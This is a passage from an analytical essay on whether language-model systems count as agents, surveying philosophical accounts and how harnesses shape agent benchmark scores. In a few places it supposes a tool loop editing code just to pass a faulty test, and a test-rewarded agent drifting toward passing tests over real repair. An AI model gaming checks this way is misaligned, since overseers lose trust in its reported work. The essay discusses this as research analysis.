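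Developers have since released much stronger models, so the method is now of more interest than the ranking. A serious limitation, which Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method assesses only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might stop taking measurements because it is pursuing that goal, rather than because it lacks a goal.

The formula also doesn't test whether a system can choose its own goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with people who were free to decide which goals to practise. People explored gradually and differed from one another. Most of the models either found one solution and kept exploiting it or performed surprisingly badly, and copies of the same model behaved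 similarly.

### Looking inside the model

Behaviour alone may also mislead because a system can make a wrong move for a good reason if its model of its environment is mistaken. Richens and Everitt (2024) give a theoretical reason to look for such a model. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they prove that any agent that performs well enough across a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment.

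Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model. They gave it text maps of mazes and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to full of walls. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest mazes to 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as going right.

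When a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model fetched it and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained probes, small classifiers used to read information from a network's activations (the numbers its units produce as it runs). The best probe identified what was in each square about 70% of the time and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves would have been optimal if the map decoded by this probe were the real maze. Of the moves that were not optimal in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal with a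 faulty picture of the maze.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the 57.9% must be coincidence, since any inaccurate map would make some wrong moves look right. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, averaging about 87%. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the way they reduced a blurred position to a single square.

Other probes suggest that the model plans. A probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict before the reasoning than after it, though even then the probe got all five moves right in only 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The map also became harder to decode after the reasoning, perhaps because the model had shifted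 from tracking where things were to working out what to do next.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check whether the model used the decoded map, the researchers replaced its activations with those from a maze where the model or the goal was in a different place. This changed the model's moves only when they did it in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text, so the map's causal role remains unproven. Written reasoning has a clearer effect. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers inserted a model's second-choice action into its reasoning. The model always switched to that action if its probability of taking the action it would otherwise have taken was still below 70%, and switched in 62.5% of cases if that probability was already 95% or more. The reasoning therefore helps determine the action, though this doesn't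 establish that the reasoning or the action serves a goal.

### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. In many situations these goals lead to the same behaviour, so an observer who picks one goes beyond what the behaviour shows.

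Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals doesn't help to identify its goal, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means, and because part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, an astronaut heading for the Evening Star is heading for Venus whether or not she knows that they are the same. Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned did no better than chance. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the observer's model of it.

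The experiment is the weakest part of the case. It compared the raw weights of many separately trained networks, whereas Arghal and colleagues read the activations of a single network as it ran. Failure at the first task doesn't imply failure at the second.

The problem of detail is more serious, but experiments can reduce it. In the leap-year repair, the tool loop might have been trying to make the function correct or merely to make the tests pass. These goals would lead to different behaviour if a test wrongly expected 29 February 1900 to exist. A loop that reports the faulty test has a different goal from one that changes the function to pass it. Each such experiment rules out some candidate goals, although some finer distinctions will always remain untested.

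Dennett had already answered the general objection. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, without thinking of the broker as wanting anything. They would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market, through countless different movements of the fingers and voice. An observer can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is "perfectly objective". Dennett accepts that when two accounts of someone's goals predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. The objection still holds in one respect, since a system need not have one exact goal for an observer to discover.

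### Four conditions and four choices

Abel and his co-authors extend the worry from goals to agency as a whole. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, who require individuality, an asymmetry between the agent and its surroundings, and norms. Abel and his co-authors divide the last requirement in two, which gives four conditions:

1. The system has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
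2. It is the source of its own actions.
3. It has a goal or norm that regulates what it does.
4. It adapts its behaviour to its inputs in pursuit of that goal.

They argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking each of these, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

The boundary is the most familiar choice. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which one can treat as part of the person or as part of the world. (The same question arises for a language model and its harness.)

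Kenton and colleagues found that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes. One of their examples is a learner with two parts, an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that predicts the reward. A detailed diagram of this learner contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser diagram contains only one.

Every system counts as pursuing some goal if the observer allows trivial ones. For example, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20° achieves the goal of outputting 20°. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, because no action is better than another. The observer therefore needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.

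Whether an agent has adapted depends on which changes in its behaviour the observer counts, just as continual learning depended on the choice of basis. The same question arose with the editing tool that counts from zero.

### Relative or arbitrary

Abel and his co-authors describe the observer's choices as arbitrary, but this need not mean that anyone can call anything an agent. A quantity can depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. For example, a passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30 has a velocity of 1 relative to the carriage and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and adding the train's velocity to the first gives the second.

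Agency, like velocity, is relative to a frame of reference, and whether a system has it is settled once the frame is fixed. If two observers agree on the variables, the goal and what counts as adapting, an experiment can settle their dispute. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, but he may still have it in a model that includes his walks around the garden. Both statements can be true because they refer to different models. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026), a formal theory of agents, also makes agency relative to stated choices and compares systems only when those choices match. It denies that this relativity is an arbitrary observer effect.

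The comparison with physics is imperfect because no general rule converts a verdict on agency from one frame to another. Kenton and colleagues offer part of one. If a diagram leaves out what an agent really values, their method will label the causes of that thing as the goal instead. Some frames for agency are also better than others. Physics gives no reason to prefer the track to the carriage, but treating a chess computer as having a goal predicts a great deal, while treating the lectern as having one predicts nothing new. Agency therefore depends on the frame, but the choice of frame is not arbitrary if the observer has a purpose, such as prediction, by which to judge frames. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one possible standard, but leave open how to choose.

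Some researchers reject this approach. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) treats agency as something a system has by determining its own actions and goals. It prefers this account to the intentional stance because the account tries to explain how action begins. Under such a theory, agency would not depend on the observer's choice, but its proponents would also need to show that such self-determination exists in a physical system.

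### Which of the five systems qualify

The one-shot model comes closer to counting as an agent under this view than under the loop view. If a developer writes in the prompt that the project numbers its months from zero, the model will write a different correction, so it adapts when told of a change in what its output will do. It cannot discover such a change itself. The formula of Everitt and colleagues also applies to it, since their cognitive-effort task requires only an answer. The one-shot model is a weak agent if adapting to information from others counts as agency, but it is not an agent if a system must learn the consequences of its own actions.

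The fixed workflow resembles the thermostat. If the test program began to report failures as passes, the workflow would go on submitting faulty corrections until its developer rewrote it, so it adapts only together with its developer. It may contain a model that would respond to information about the fault, but no step in the workflow gives the model that information.

The tool loop qualifies as an agent on its own, because it can detect that a tool has changed and act differently in the same session. Treating it as wanting to repair the function also helps predict behaviour that its code doesn't reveal, such as that it will probably rerun the tests after an edit. Adding a notes file lets the loop carry an adaptation into later sessions, which makes it more adaptable over a longer timescale but doesn't change whether it qualifies. The weight-updating agent qualifies through both its loop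 and its training. However, its training rewards passing tests, so over several months the goal that best predicts its behaviour might shift from repairing software to passing tests.

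## The view that language-model systems have no agency of their own

A goal can predict a system's behaviour without belonging to the system. Some critics accept that a tool loop behaves as if it wanted to repair a function, but still deny that it is an agent. Philosophers who base their account of agency on living things argue that it is a real property that language models lack. Critics who draw on sociology and anthropology argue that agency is a status people grant, not a property of any individual.

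### What a bacterium has and ChatGPT lacks

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) makes the biological case in detail. It applies to ChatGPT the 2009 definition, co-written by Barandiaran, that requires individuality, norms and an asymmetry between an agent and its surroundings. A clear example of an agent under this definition is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water, which makes it an individual. It would die without food, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. It also changes its own movements to reach the sugar, which makes it the source of the action. A hospital patient may benefit just as much from a nurse's care without acting.

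A language model fails the individuality condition because people build it and keep it running, and its own activity does nothing to sustain it. The individual is also hard to identify, since candidates include the text, the mathematical operations and the hardware. The model fails the norms condition because developers choose the measure of error that shapes it, and nothing is at stake for the model when it gets something wrong. It fails the asymmetry condition only partly. It responds only when prompted, but each word it writes becomes part of its next input, so it has some influence over its later behaviour.

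Memory and tools increase that influence. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the plain model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency through notes and photographs. They consider five additions: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and groups of cooperating models. These let a model direct its own behavior to some extent, but in their view it still has no agency of its own, because a notes file doesn't make a system sustain itself or give it its own norms.

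Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without supervision, but it cannot define its own identity or norms. ChatGPT's output looks purposeful because people wrote the training text for their own purposes, and further training keeps the output within limits that people find acceptable. Barandiaran and Almendros accept "autonomous agent" as an engineering term for a program that efficiently completes a series of tasks, but they deny that such a program is an agent in the way a person is.

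Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence looks weak now. They say that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it, but in the leap-year repair the tool loop corrected its rule after a failed test, with no new request from a person. They could reply that people supplied the test and the standard of success. Their argument would then depend entirely on where norms come from, and people get many of their own norms from parents and employers. Barandiaran and Almendros answer that people can make an outside norm their own by building it into an identity that their actions maintain. For example, a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right partly because she sees herself as a philosopher. They add that an agent of this kind could also revolt, so the absence of such agency in language models may be a safety feature.

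Suppose a tool loop had to pay for its own servers by repairing software, and stopped running when the money ran out. Failure would threaten its existence, and a successful repair would be good for it roughly as sugar is good for a bacterium. It still wouldn't produce its own weights or hardware. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that digital systems could have genuine agency in the future, so they object to how present systems are organised rather than to silicon. But their conditions don't specify how much of its own upkeep a program would have to handle to count as an agent.

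Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, draw a similar line. They use "agentic" for systems that give an impression of agency and "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which so far means only organisms. They call language-model agents a facade, partly because the systems run on arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and "beliefs" and "goals" are only an interpretation of that arithmetic. This is a poor reason because, as Barandiaran and Almendros explain, a person can also be described, at a fine enough scale, as a collection of mindless random processes. A system's abilities depend on how those processes fit together.

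### Sampling, choosing and commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, starts from moral responsibility instead of biology. The argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that responsibility requires.
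4. Language models have neither such thoughts nor such ownership.
5. They are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

The second premise depends on a distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning. If someone thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, that person is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room is malfunctioning but not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet holds that a language model's output, like the thermometer's, has only derived meaning.

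Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers, which may look like choice. Suppose a model gives "submit" a probability of 0.7 and "wait" a probability of 0.3. The software will pick "submit" in about seven runs out of ten, but Keshet holds that nobody has chosen anything, since choice requires an author who endorses the result. The same applies to a reasoning model that generates several solutions and keeps the most common one. A model may also write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without treating either statement as binding.

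The point about randomness is correct, but it does little to show that models lack agency. If the software always picked the most probable word, the randomness would disappear and the model would be no more or less of an agent than before. The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise, which Keshet supports partly with a description of training that leaves out reinforcement learning. On that description, a model learns only to predict text that people wrote, and sampling begins after training is over. But Barandiaran and Almendros describe reinforcement learning methods in which a model produces its own chains of reasoning and developers reward the better ones, so the model does learn from what it sampled. That doesn't prove that its outputs mean anything to it, but the argument needs to account for this kind of training.

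Keshet also argues that a model trained only on text has no connection to what the words refer to. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, describe an experiment that complicates this argument. A model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the model's moves changed. Freire and colleagues don't think this result establishes understanding, and they find no strong evidence that AI systems have the forms of agency that people attribute to them in certain contexts.

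Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is about responsibility rather than agency. A dog that digs up a flower bed is an agent on most accounts, though few people would hold it morally responsible. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that works with some independence toward the goals people give it but has no intentions or responsibility of its own, a description that fits the tool loop well.

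### Philosophers who ask for less

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also thinks that AI lacks understanding, but concludes that agency doesn't need it. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of one of his lectures, presents AI as a new kind of agency in which successful action no longer depends on intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros instead call language models collective intelligence without agency, since the models draw on what millions of people have written but perform no actions. Both sides agree that the systems solve problems without intending to, but they disagree about whether an effect produced without intention can be an action.

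In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) gives a more exact condition. The system's learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, so that it learns to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. This adds to the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that an action is behaviour caused by an internal state through a connection the system has learned. For example, a bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts when it sees red and pecks. Butlin adds the requirement because AlexNet, a 2012 network that learned to label photographs, also meets Dretske's conditions but doesn't seem to pursue anything.

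Q-learning shows how this can happen. Suppose a simple learner can read a file, which earns nothing, and then edit it, which earns 10 when the tests pass. Its estimates start at 0, its step size is 0.5, and it discounts later rewards by 0.9. After the first success, its estimate for editing rises to

0.5 × 10 = 5.

On the second attempt, its estimate for reading rises as well, to

0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25.

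Reading has never earned a reward itself, but the learner now values it for what it leads to. AlexNet could not learn to value an action this way, because the labels it assigned did not affect which photograph it received next.

By this standard, a language model that has learned only to predict text isn't an agent, since its predictions during training didn't affect its later inputs. Toolformer would therefore not qualify even if its developers removed the limit of one call, though that change would make it an agent on the loop view. A model rewarded for completing long sequences of tool calls seems to qualify. It would remain an agent after its developers froze its weights, because Butlin holds that agency depends on the learning that produced the behaviour, not on whether the learning continues.

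Because this view emphasizes a system's history, Butlin accepts that a network that learned by imitation to do exactly what an agent does would not itself be an agent. Developers already do something close to this. Barandiaran and Almendros describe how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had a large model write out examples of good reasoning and then trained smaller models on them. The large model might count as an agent and a small one might not, even if they behaved alike, which makes the distinction a strange one for anyone who wants to predict what a system will do.

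Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, planning, and acting for reasons. To be an agent at all, a system needs only minimal goal-directedness, meaning that it seeks certain states in many situations and restores them after a disturbance. A chess program meets this condition, but a pocket calculator and a robot that moves at random do not. Dung thinks a sufficiently complex language model also meets it, because the best way to predict the model's behavior is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. Butlin, by contrast, does not count such a model as an agent. Without additions, however, the model has no autonomy, because it waits for a prompt, and no direct effect on the world, because it produces only text.

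Butlin and Dung also disagree about what it takes to act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that a learner can act for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. Dung counts that as a stronger form of goal-directedness. He thinks acting for reasons typically also requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and reject them. This is close to what Keshet means by commitment, but Dung doesn't require it for agency in general.

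Dung assumes from the start that artificial agents are possible, because a theory that excluded them all could not describe how they differ. Barandiaran and Almendros could object that this assumes what they deny. Dung answers that agency may turn out to need biology, but that researchers should have to discover this rather than write it into the definition. Which view is more useful depends largely on the purpose. The bacterium is a good place to start when explaining how anything came to act on its own behalf, but the thin conditions are more useful for comparing programs, since biological criteria give the same result for a chatbot and for a loop that can switch off the heating in hundreds of offices.

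### Agency as a status that people grant

In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle reject the question all these philosophers are trying to answer. They argue that nobody can find agency by examining an individual, because an agent is something that other people treat as answerable for what it does. Anthropologists can sometimes observe this in grammar. In Samoan, how a speaker marks the subject of a sentence can suggest whether the speaker regards it as an agent.

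Timaite and Castelle borrow a two-part account of agency from the linguistic anthropologists Enfield and Kockelman. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability means being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having a duty to act. Timaite and Castelle then search for highly cited papers on AI agents, follow the citations in both directions and compare a few typical definitions with this account.

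Their table contains six definitions from the 1990s, including those of Russell and Norvig, Wooldridge and Jennings, and Franklin and Graesser. All six include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any of the three elements of accountability, and the one element it includes is the obligation to return a favour. The selection was small and deliberate, so it can't show how common it was to omit accountability. The omission is a mistake only if agency depends on accountability, which the table can't establish.

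Timaite and Castelle argue that if agency is a status, it makes no sense to say that one model has more of it than another. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured", and use this to criticize Chan and colleagues' "increasing agency" and OpenAI's "agenticness". Instead, the number of people who treat programs as agents may be increasing. They object to experiments on deception for a similar reason: a researcher who prompts a model to achieve something that requires deceit has already treated it as able to anticipate others and bound to follow instructions. In their view, the model is then an agent only for researchers who see it as one.

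Timaite and Castelle also see a commercial motive. A company that persuades the public that its product acts by itself can blame the product when something goes wrong. They warn that legal personhood for AI would open the way to such "agency washing". The incentive is plausible, but it does not show that the tactic works. A study they cite in a footnote suggests that it may not, since people who see a robot cause harm tend to look for a human to hold accountable. Keshet also leaves responsibility with designers, deployers, users and institutions, while treating agency as something that individuals have. One can therefore reject companies' attempts to shift blame without accepting that agency is a status.

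### What remains when the word is gone

The obvious reply to Timaite and Castelle is that systems differ in measurable ways whatever people call them. For example, a tool loop that corrects a heating system's software can turn off the boilers without going through a person only if it has a tool for installing its corrections. Dung argues that every dimension of his account can be studied empirically. In one method from animal research, the experimenter makes a reward worthless and checks whether the animal stops working for it. In a comparable test, the experimenter would tell the tool loop that developers are about to delete the function it is repairing, and record whether it carries on.

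People's attributions of agency are also a poor guide to these differences. Dung sets aside studies of when people see agency in machines, because superficial features such as appearance strongly influence their judgments. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which viewers of a simple animation saw pursuit, conflict and fear in the movements of triangles and circles. Such impressions give a safety engineer no information about the shapes themselves.

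Timaite and Castelle could accept all of this and still say that "agency" is the wrong word for the capacities and risks these tests measure. But control, composition and anticipation make up half of their own account of agency, and a system can surely be better or worse at each. Their stronger point is that no test of capacities determines who should answer for the damage. People have to decide that, and Timaite and Castelle favour licensing. Their example is California, which has granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate within limits.

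Critics of AI agency can't simply combine the argument that agency is a social status with the biological argument, because in the biological account bacteria were agents long before anyone existed to call them that. Barandiaran and Almendros also explicitly refuse to leave the nature of language models to social convention. A successful advertising campaign could help turn a chatbot into an agent if agency is a status, but not if it depends on how a system sustains itself.

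### Whether learning in use would change the answer

Of the arguments that today's systems are not agents, learning in use would most weaken Timaite and Castelle's and least weaken Keshet's. Timaite and Castelle suggest that blaming an AI agent for a failure would be strange or pointless, because present models cannot learn continually. Blaming the weight-updating agent could have a point, since a bad rating could feed into its training and change what it does next time. Even a complaint in a notes file might have some effect. However, Timaite and Castelle also ask whether a system can reliably explain what it did, and whether anyone would give it a gift and expect one in return. Learning doesn't guarantee either. Under their theory, a system that learns would still become an agent only when people held it to account.

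Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model's own activity does not directly affect it. That isn't true of the weight-updating agent. They also allow that habits, and not only metabolism, can be the basis of an identity, because people become who they are partly by repeating what they do. An agent whose successful repairs strengthen its ways of repairing things has something a little like habits. But its developers still decide what to reward, so the objection about norms still applies.

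On Keshet's view, a weight update would change the probabilities of a system's outputs without making any of them the system's own commitment. On Butlin's view, a model that had only learned to predict text could become an agent by learning in use, provided that the learning was based on rewards for whole sequences of actions. A model that had already been trained that way would already be an agent, even with frozen weights, so learning in use would not change its status.

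### The verdict on the five systems

On Barandiaran and Almendros's account, none of the five systems is an agent, and on Keshet's, none can bear responsibility. The tool loop comes closer than the one-shot model to being the source of its own behaviour. Adding the notes file and the weight updates brings it slightly closer still, but neither gives it norms of its own.

On Butlin's account, which of the five systems are agents depends on how the developers trained the model they all share. If it learned only to predict text, the first four systems are not agents, while the weight-updating agent gradually becomes one as rewards for whole repairs shape its behaviour. If its training already rewarded sequences of actions, the tool loop is an agent with or without notes. The one-shot model's single answer might then also be an action, and the fixed workflow might contain an agent, though the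 workflow itself would not be one.

On Dung's account, the one-shot model is a minimal agent with no direct effect on the world. The tool loop does have such an effect, and the weight-updating agent gains some autonomy because it relies more on what it has learned for itself. The fixed workflow is probably closer to the pocket calculator, since its next step can be predicted from its code. For Timaite and Castelle, a system's design can't determine whether it is an agent. The same tool loop could be an agent in a company that holds it answerable for its repairs and ordinary software in a company that doesn't.

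## Where the agent ends, and what benchmarks therefore measure

These verdicts all assume agreement on which parts make up the system. "The tool loop" could mean the language model alone, the model and its harness, or the model, harness and tools together. The choice matters to benchmark builders because it determines which parts get credit for a score.

Surveys of tool use tend to put tools outside the agent. Wang, Cheng and colleagues start from a definition of animal tool use, in which a tool is an object in the animal's surroundings. They conclude that a language model's tools must also be external to the model and part of its environment. By this definition, `run_tests` would be external to the model in the tool loop, just as the stone an otter uses to open a shell is external to the otter.

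Surveys of agents often draw a wider boundary. The four-module design makes memory part of the agent, and Bent describes a 2023 design by Lilian Weng that builds an agent from planning, memory and tools. Including tools in the agent conflicts with Wang, Cheng and colleagues, who place tools in the environment, which most definitions separate from the agent. They also place tools outside the model, but that alone would not cause a conflict, since a program can be outside the model and still be part of the agent.

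Some papers use both boundaries. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) first describes agents that "integrate machine learning models with tools, memory, and knowledge". But its explanation of how a test works makes the tools part of the task, and its checklist treats an unavailable tool as a fault in the task. A broken search tool would therefore count against the agent under the first description and against the benchmark's designers under the second.

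### What changes with the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* borrows Bohr's example of a person with a stick, in which the best boundary between the person and their surroundings depends on what the person is doing. Someone using the stick to feel their way along a dark corridor notices the wall at the stick's far end, so it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person. When they put the stick down to look at it, it is just another object. Similarly, a search tool can count as part of the agent while the tool loop uses it to look for the faulty date function, but it is outside the agent if the loop's next job is to repair the search tool.

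*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows what depends on where researchers draw the boundary between agent and environment in reinforcement learning. Programs that learn video games commonly shrink the screen image before their neural network reads it. Researchers can treat the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player. For many algorithms, this choice does not affect what the program does, but it changes some of the quantities researchers use to describe the program.

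Suppose a game shows a small arrow that points left or right at random, and the player earns 1 point for moving that way and 0 otherwise. Shrinking the image blurs the arrow away, so the program playing the game can only guess and averages 0.5. If the shrinking counts as part of the game, the program is optimal, because no player could average more. If it counts as part of the program, a better player could earn 1 point every time, so the program gets only half of what is possible.

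Jiang's own example is even simpler. Two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. A program that cannot tell them apart predicts 0.5 for both. If the confusion belongs to the environment, there is really only one situation with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. If it belongs to the program, the prediction is wrong in both situations. A standard theorem then guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 in the first case, but only

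0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

in the second, which is no guarantee at all because the reward is never negative. The program earns 0.5 on average either way.

Jiang lists the best possible policy and the best possible score among the quantities that depend on where the agent's boundary is drawn, whereas the average score of a fixed policy does not depend on it. The goal-directedness formula of Everitt and colleagues includes the best score a system could achieve with its abilities, which depends on whether its tools count as part of those abilities.

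A benchmark score is an average for a fixed system, so redrawing the boundary between agent and environment does not change it. But the boundary determines whether a second test with a different harness evaluates a different agent, because the harness is part of the agent, or the same agent in a different environment.

### The same model in a different harness

Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and to compare complete agents. *An In-depth Survey of Large Language Model-based Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2023) describes one benchmark for comparing "agent architectures equipped with different LLMs", which treats the model as a replaceable part of the agent. It describes another, AgentBench, as evaluating the language model itself. AI companies mostly publish scores under their models' names.

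A score published this way can hide how much the harness contributed. Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark in a standard harness and 95% in one adapted to it, while a rival scores 80% in the standard harness.

Comparing the first model's 95% with the rival's 80% would compare two different pairs of model and harness, rather than the models alone. The rival's score in a harness adapted to it is missing, so nobody can tell whether the first model gains unusually from an adapted harness or whether any good model would gain as much.

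*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) varied the harness while keeping the models and tasks the same. It used *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a customer-service test. The model under test talks to a customer simulated by another language model and calls tools that read and change a company's database, while following the company's rules. The benchmark comes with four harnesses. "Tool-calling" uses the model's built-in format for calls, "few-shot" adds examples to the prompt, "Act" has the model write each action as text, and "ReAct" has it write out its reasoning first.

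Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models in all four harnesses on the same 15 shopping tasks, with one attempt at each:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o scored 0.267 lower with ReAct than with tool-calling. Its rank also changed, from a tie with Sonnet under Act to last place under ReAct.

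These differences rest on very few tasks, since a drop of 0.267 is four tasks out of 15. GPT-4o's result changed on eight tasks, six of them in favour of tool-calling, and eight tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. When the researchers repeated one of the twelve combinations unchanged, Sonnet's score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. They therefore present the figures as estimates and claim no statistically significant effect. All three models did worst under ReAct, which is stronger evidence than any single comparison, but the changes in rank could easily be noise.

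They also calculated that the choice of harness explained about 2.9% of the variation in results and the choice of model about 0.8%, while differences between tasks explained much more. The ratio between the harness and model effects would probably be different if they had included a much weaker model, because the three they tested had similar scores.

The original τ-bench experiments contain a slightly smaller effect that arguably also comes from the harness. When Yao and colleagues removed the airline's rules from GPT-4o's prompt, its success rate on airline tasks fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. On shopping tasks, where the rules are closer to common sense, it fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. A company that deployed this system would probably keep the rules with its other standing instructions to the model, which are part of the harness, though most people would call the rules part of the task.

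### When the harness does the work

A harness can also make the decisions that a benchmark is supposed to test. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. A model must collect trade records page by page from an unreliable mock service, remove duplicates and rows of totals, and submit the rest. In the original harness, fixed code retried failed requests, turned the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the records. The language models Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8.

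The scoring was also faulty. It checked the form of a submission and the system's own log of its work, but did not compare the records to the correct answers. An invented set of records scored 0.987 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as the correct set.

The differences between the models appeared properly only when both the harness and the scoring were corrected. With the original harness, seven models submitted identical files, so they tied under both the old scoring and a new one that checked the records. When the models had to make the decisions themselves, the old scoring gave some credit to entirely wrong submissions. With both corrections, four models scored 1.0 on the task with duplicate records, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and two scored 0.

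The original harness was a workflow by Anthropic's distinction, because fixed code determined almost every step. Someone who holds the loop view could say the benchmark did not test an agent until the researchers let the models make the decisions.

They conclude from this that a score supports a claim about a model's ability only if the model makes every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure. If the harness makes some of them, the researchers can return those decisions to the model or present the score as the performance of the whole system. The same condition helps to judge a harness adapted to one model. If the harness only presents the tasks in a format that suits the model, the model does all the reasoning. If it also plans or searches for the model, the harness does some of the reasoning.

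Removing parts of the harness can create a different problem, where a model looks incompetent because it lacks features that any sensible developer would provide. In the slimmed-down harness, a model had to write out every cleaned record in its submission. One task had 750 records of about 54 tokens each, or roughly 40,000 tokens, while the models could write only 6,000 or 12,000. None of the models tested on it scored above 0.13, and the task measured the length limit more than the models' judgement. On smaller tasks, Llama 3.3 submitted empty files, although it had collected about 83% of the records when the harness handled the clerical work.

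### Whether agent benchmarks define "agent"

Bent argues that recent benchmarks leave their assumptions unstated, testing supposed components of agency without properly defining an agent. She names τ-bench, AgentBench and SmartPlay. The τ-bench and AgentBench papers largely support her criticism.

In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues define almost everything except what makes something an agent. They specify the database's state, how each tool changes it, how the simulated customer behaves, and a reward that is 1 only if the final database is correct and the customer has received the necessary information. They also list what agents need in practice, such as following rules and behaving consistently, but a bad agent could fail all of these standards and still be an agent. In effect, an agent in τ-bench is whatever fills one side of the conversation. It can take up to 30 actions, each a tool call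 or a message to the customer, which comes close to the loop view without stating it.

In a section with "definition" in its title, *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) defines what it means to evaluate a language model as an agent. It treats the evaluation as a decision process with states, actions, instructions, rewards and observations, and calls the model inside that process an agent without defining the term there. The introduction describes agents more generally as entities that can make decisions and carry out actions in particular environments, which is so broad that a thermostat might qualify. Liu, Yu and colleagues also use the word for a level of skill when they write that GPT-4 is not yet qualified as a "practically usable agent".

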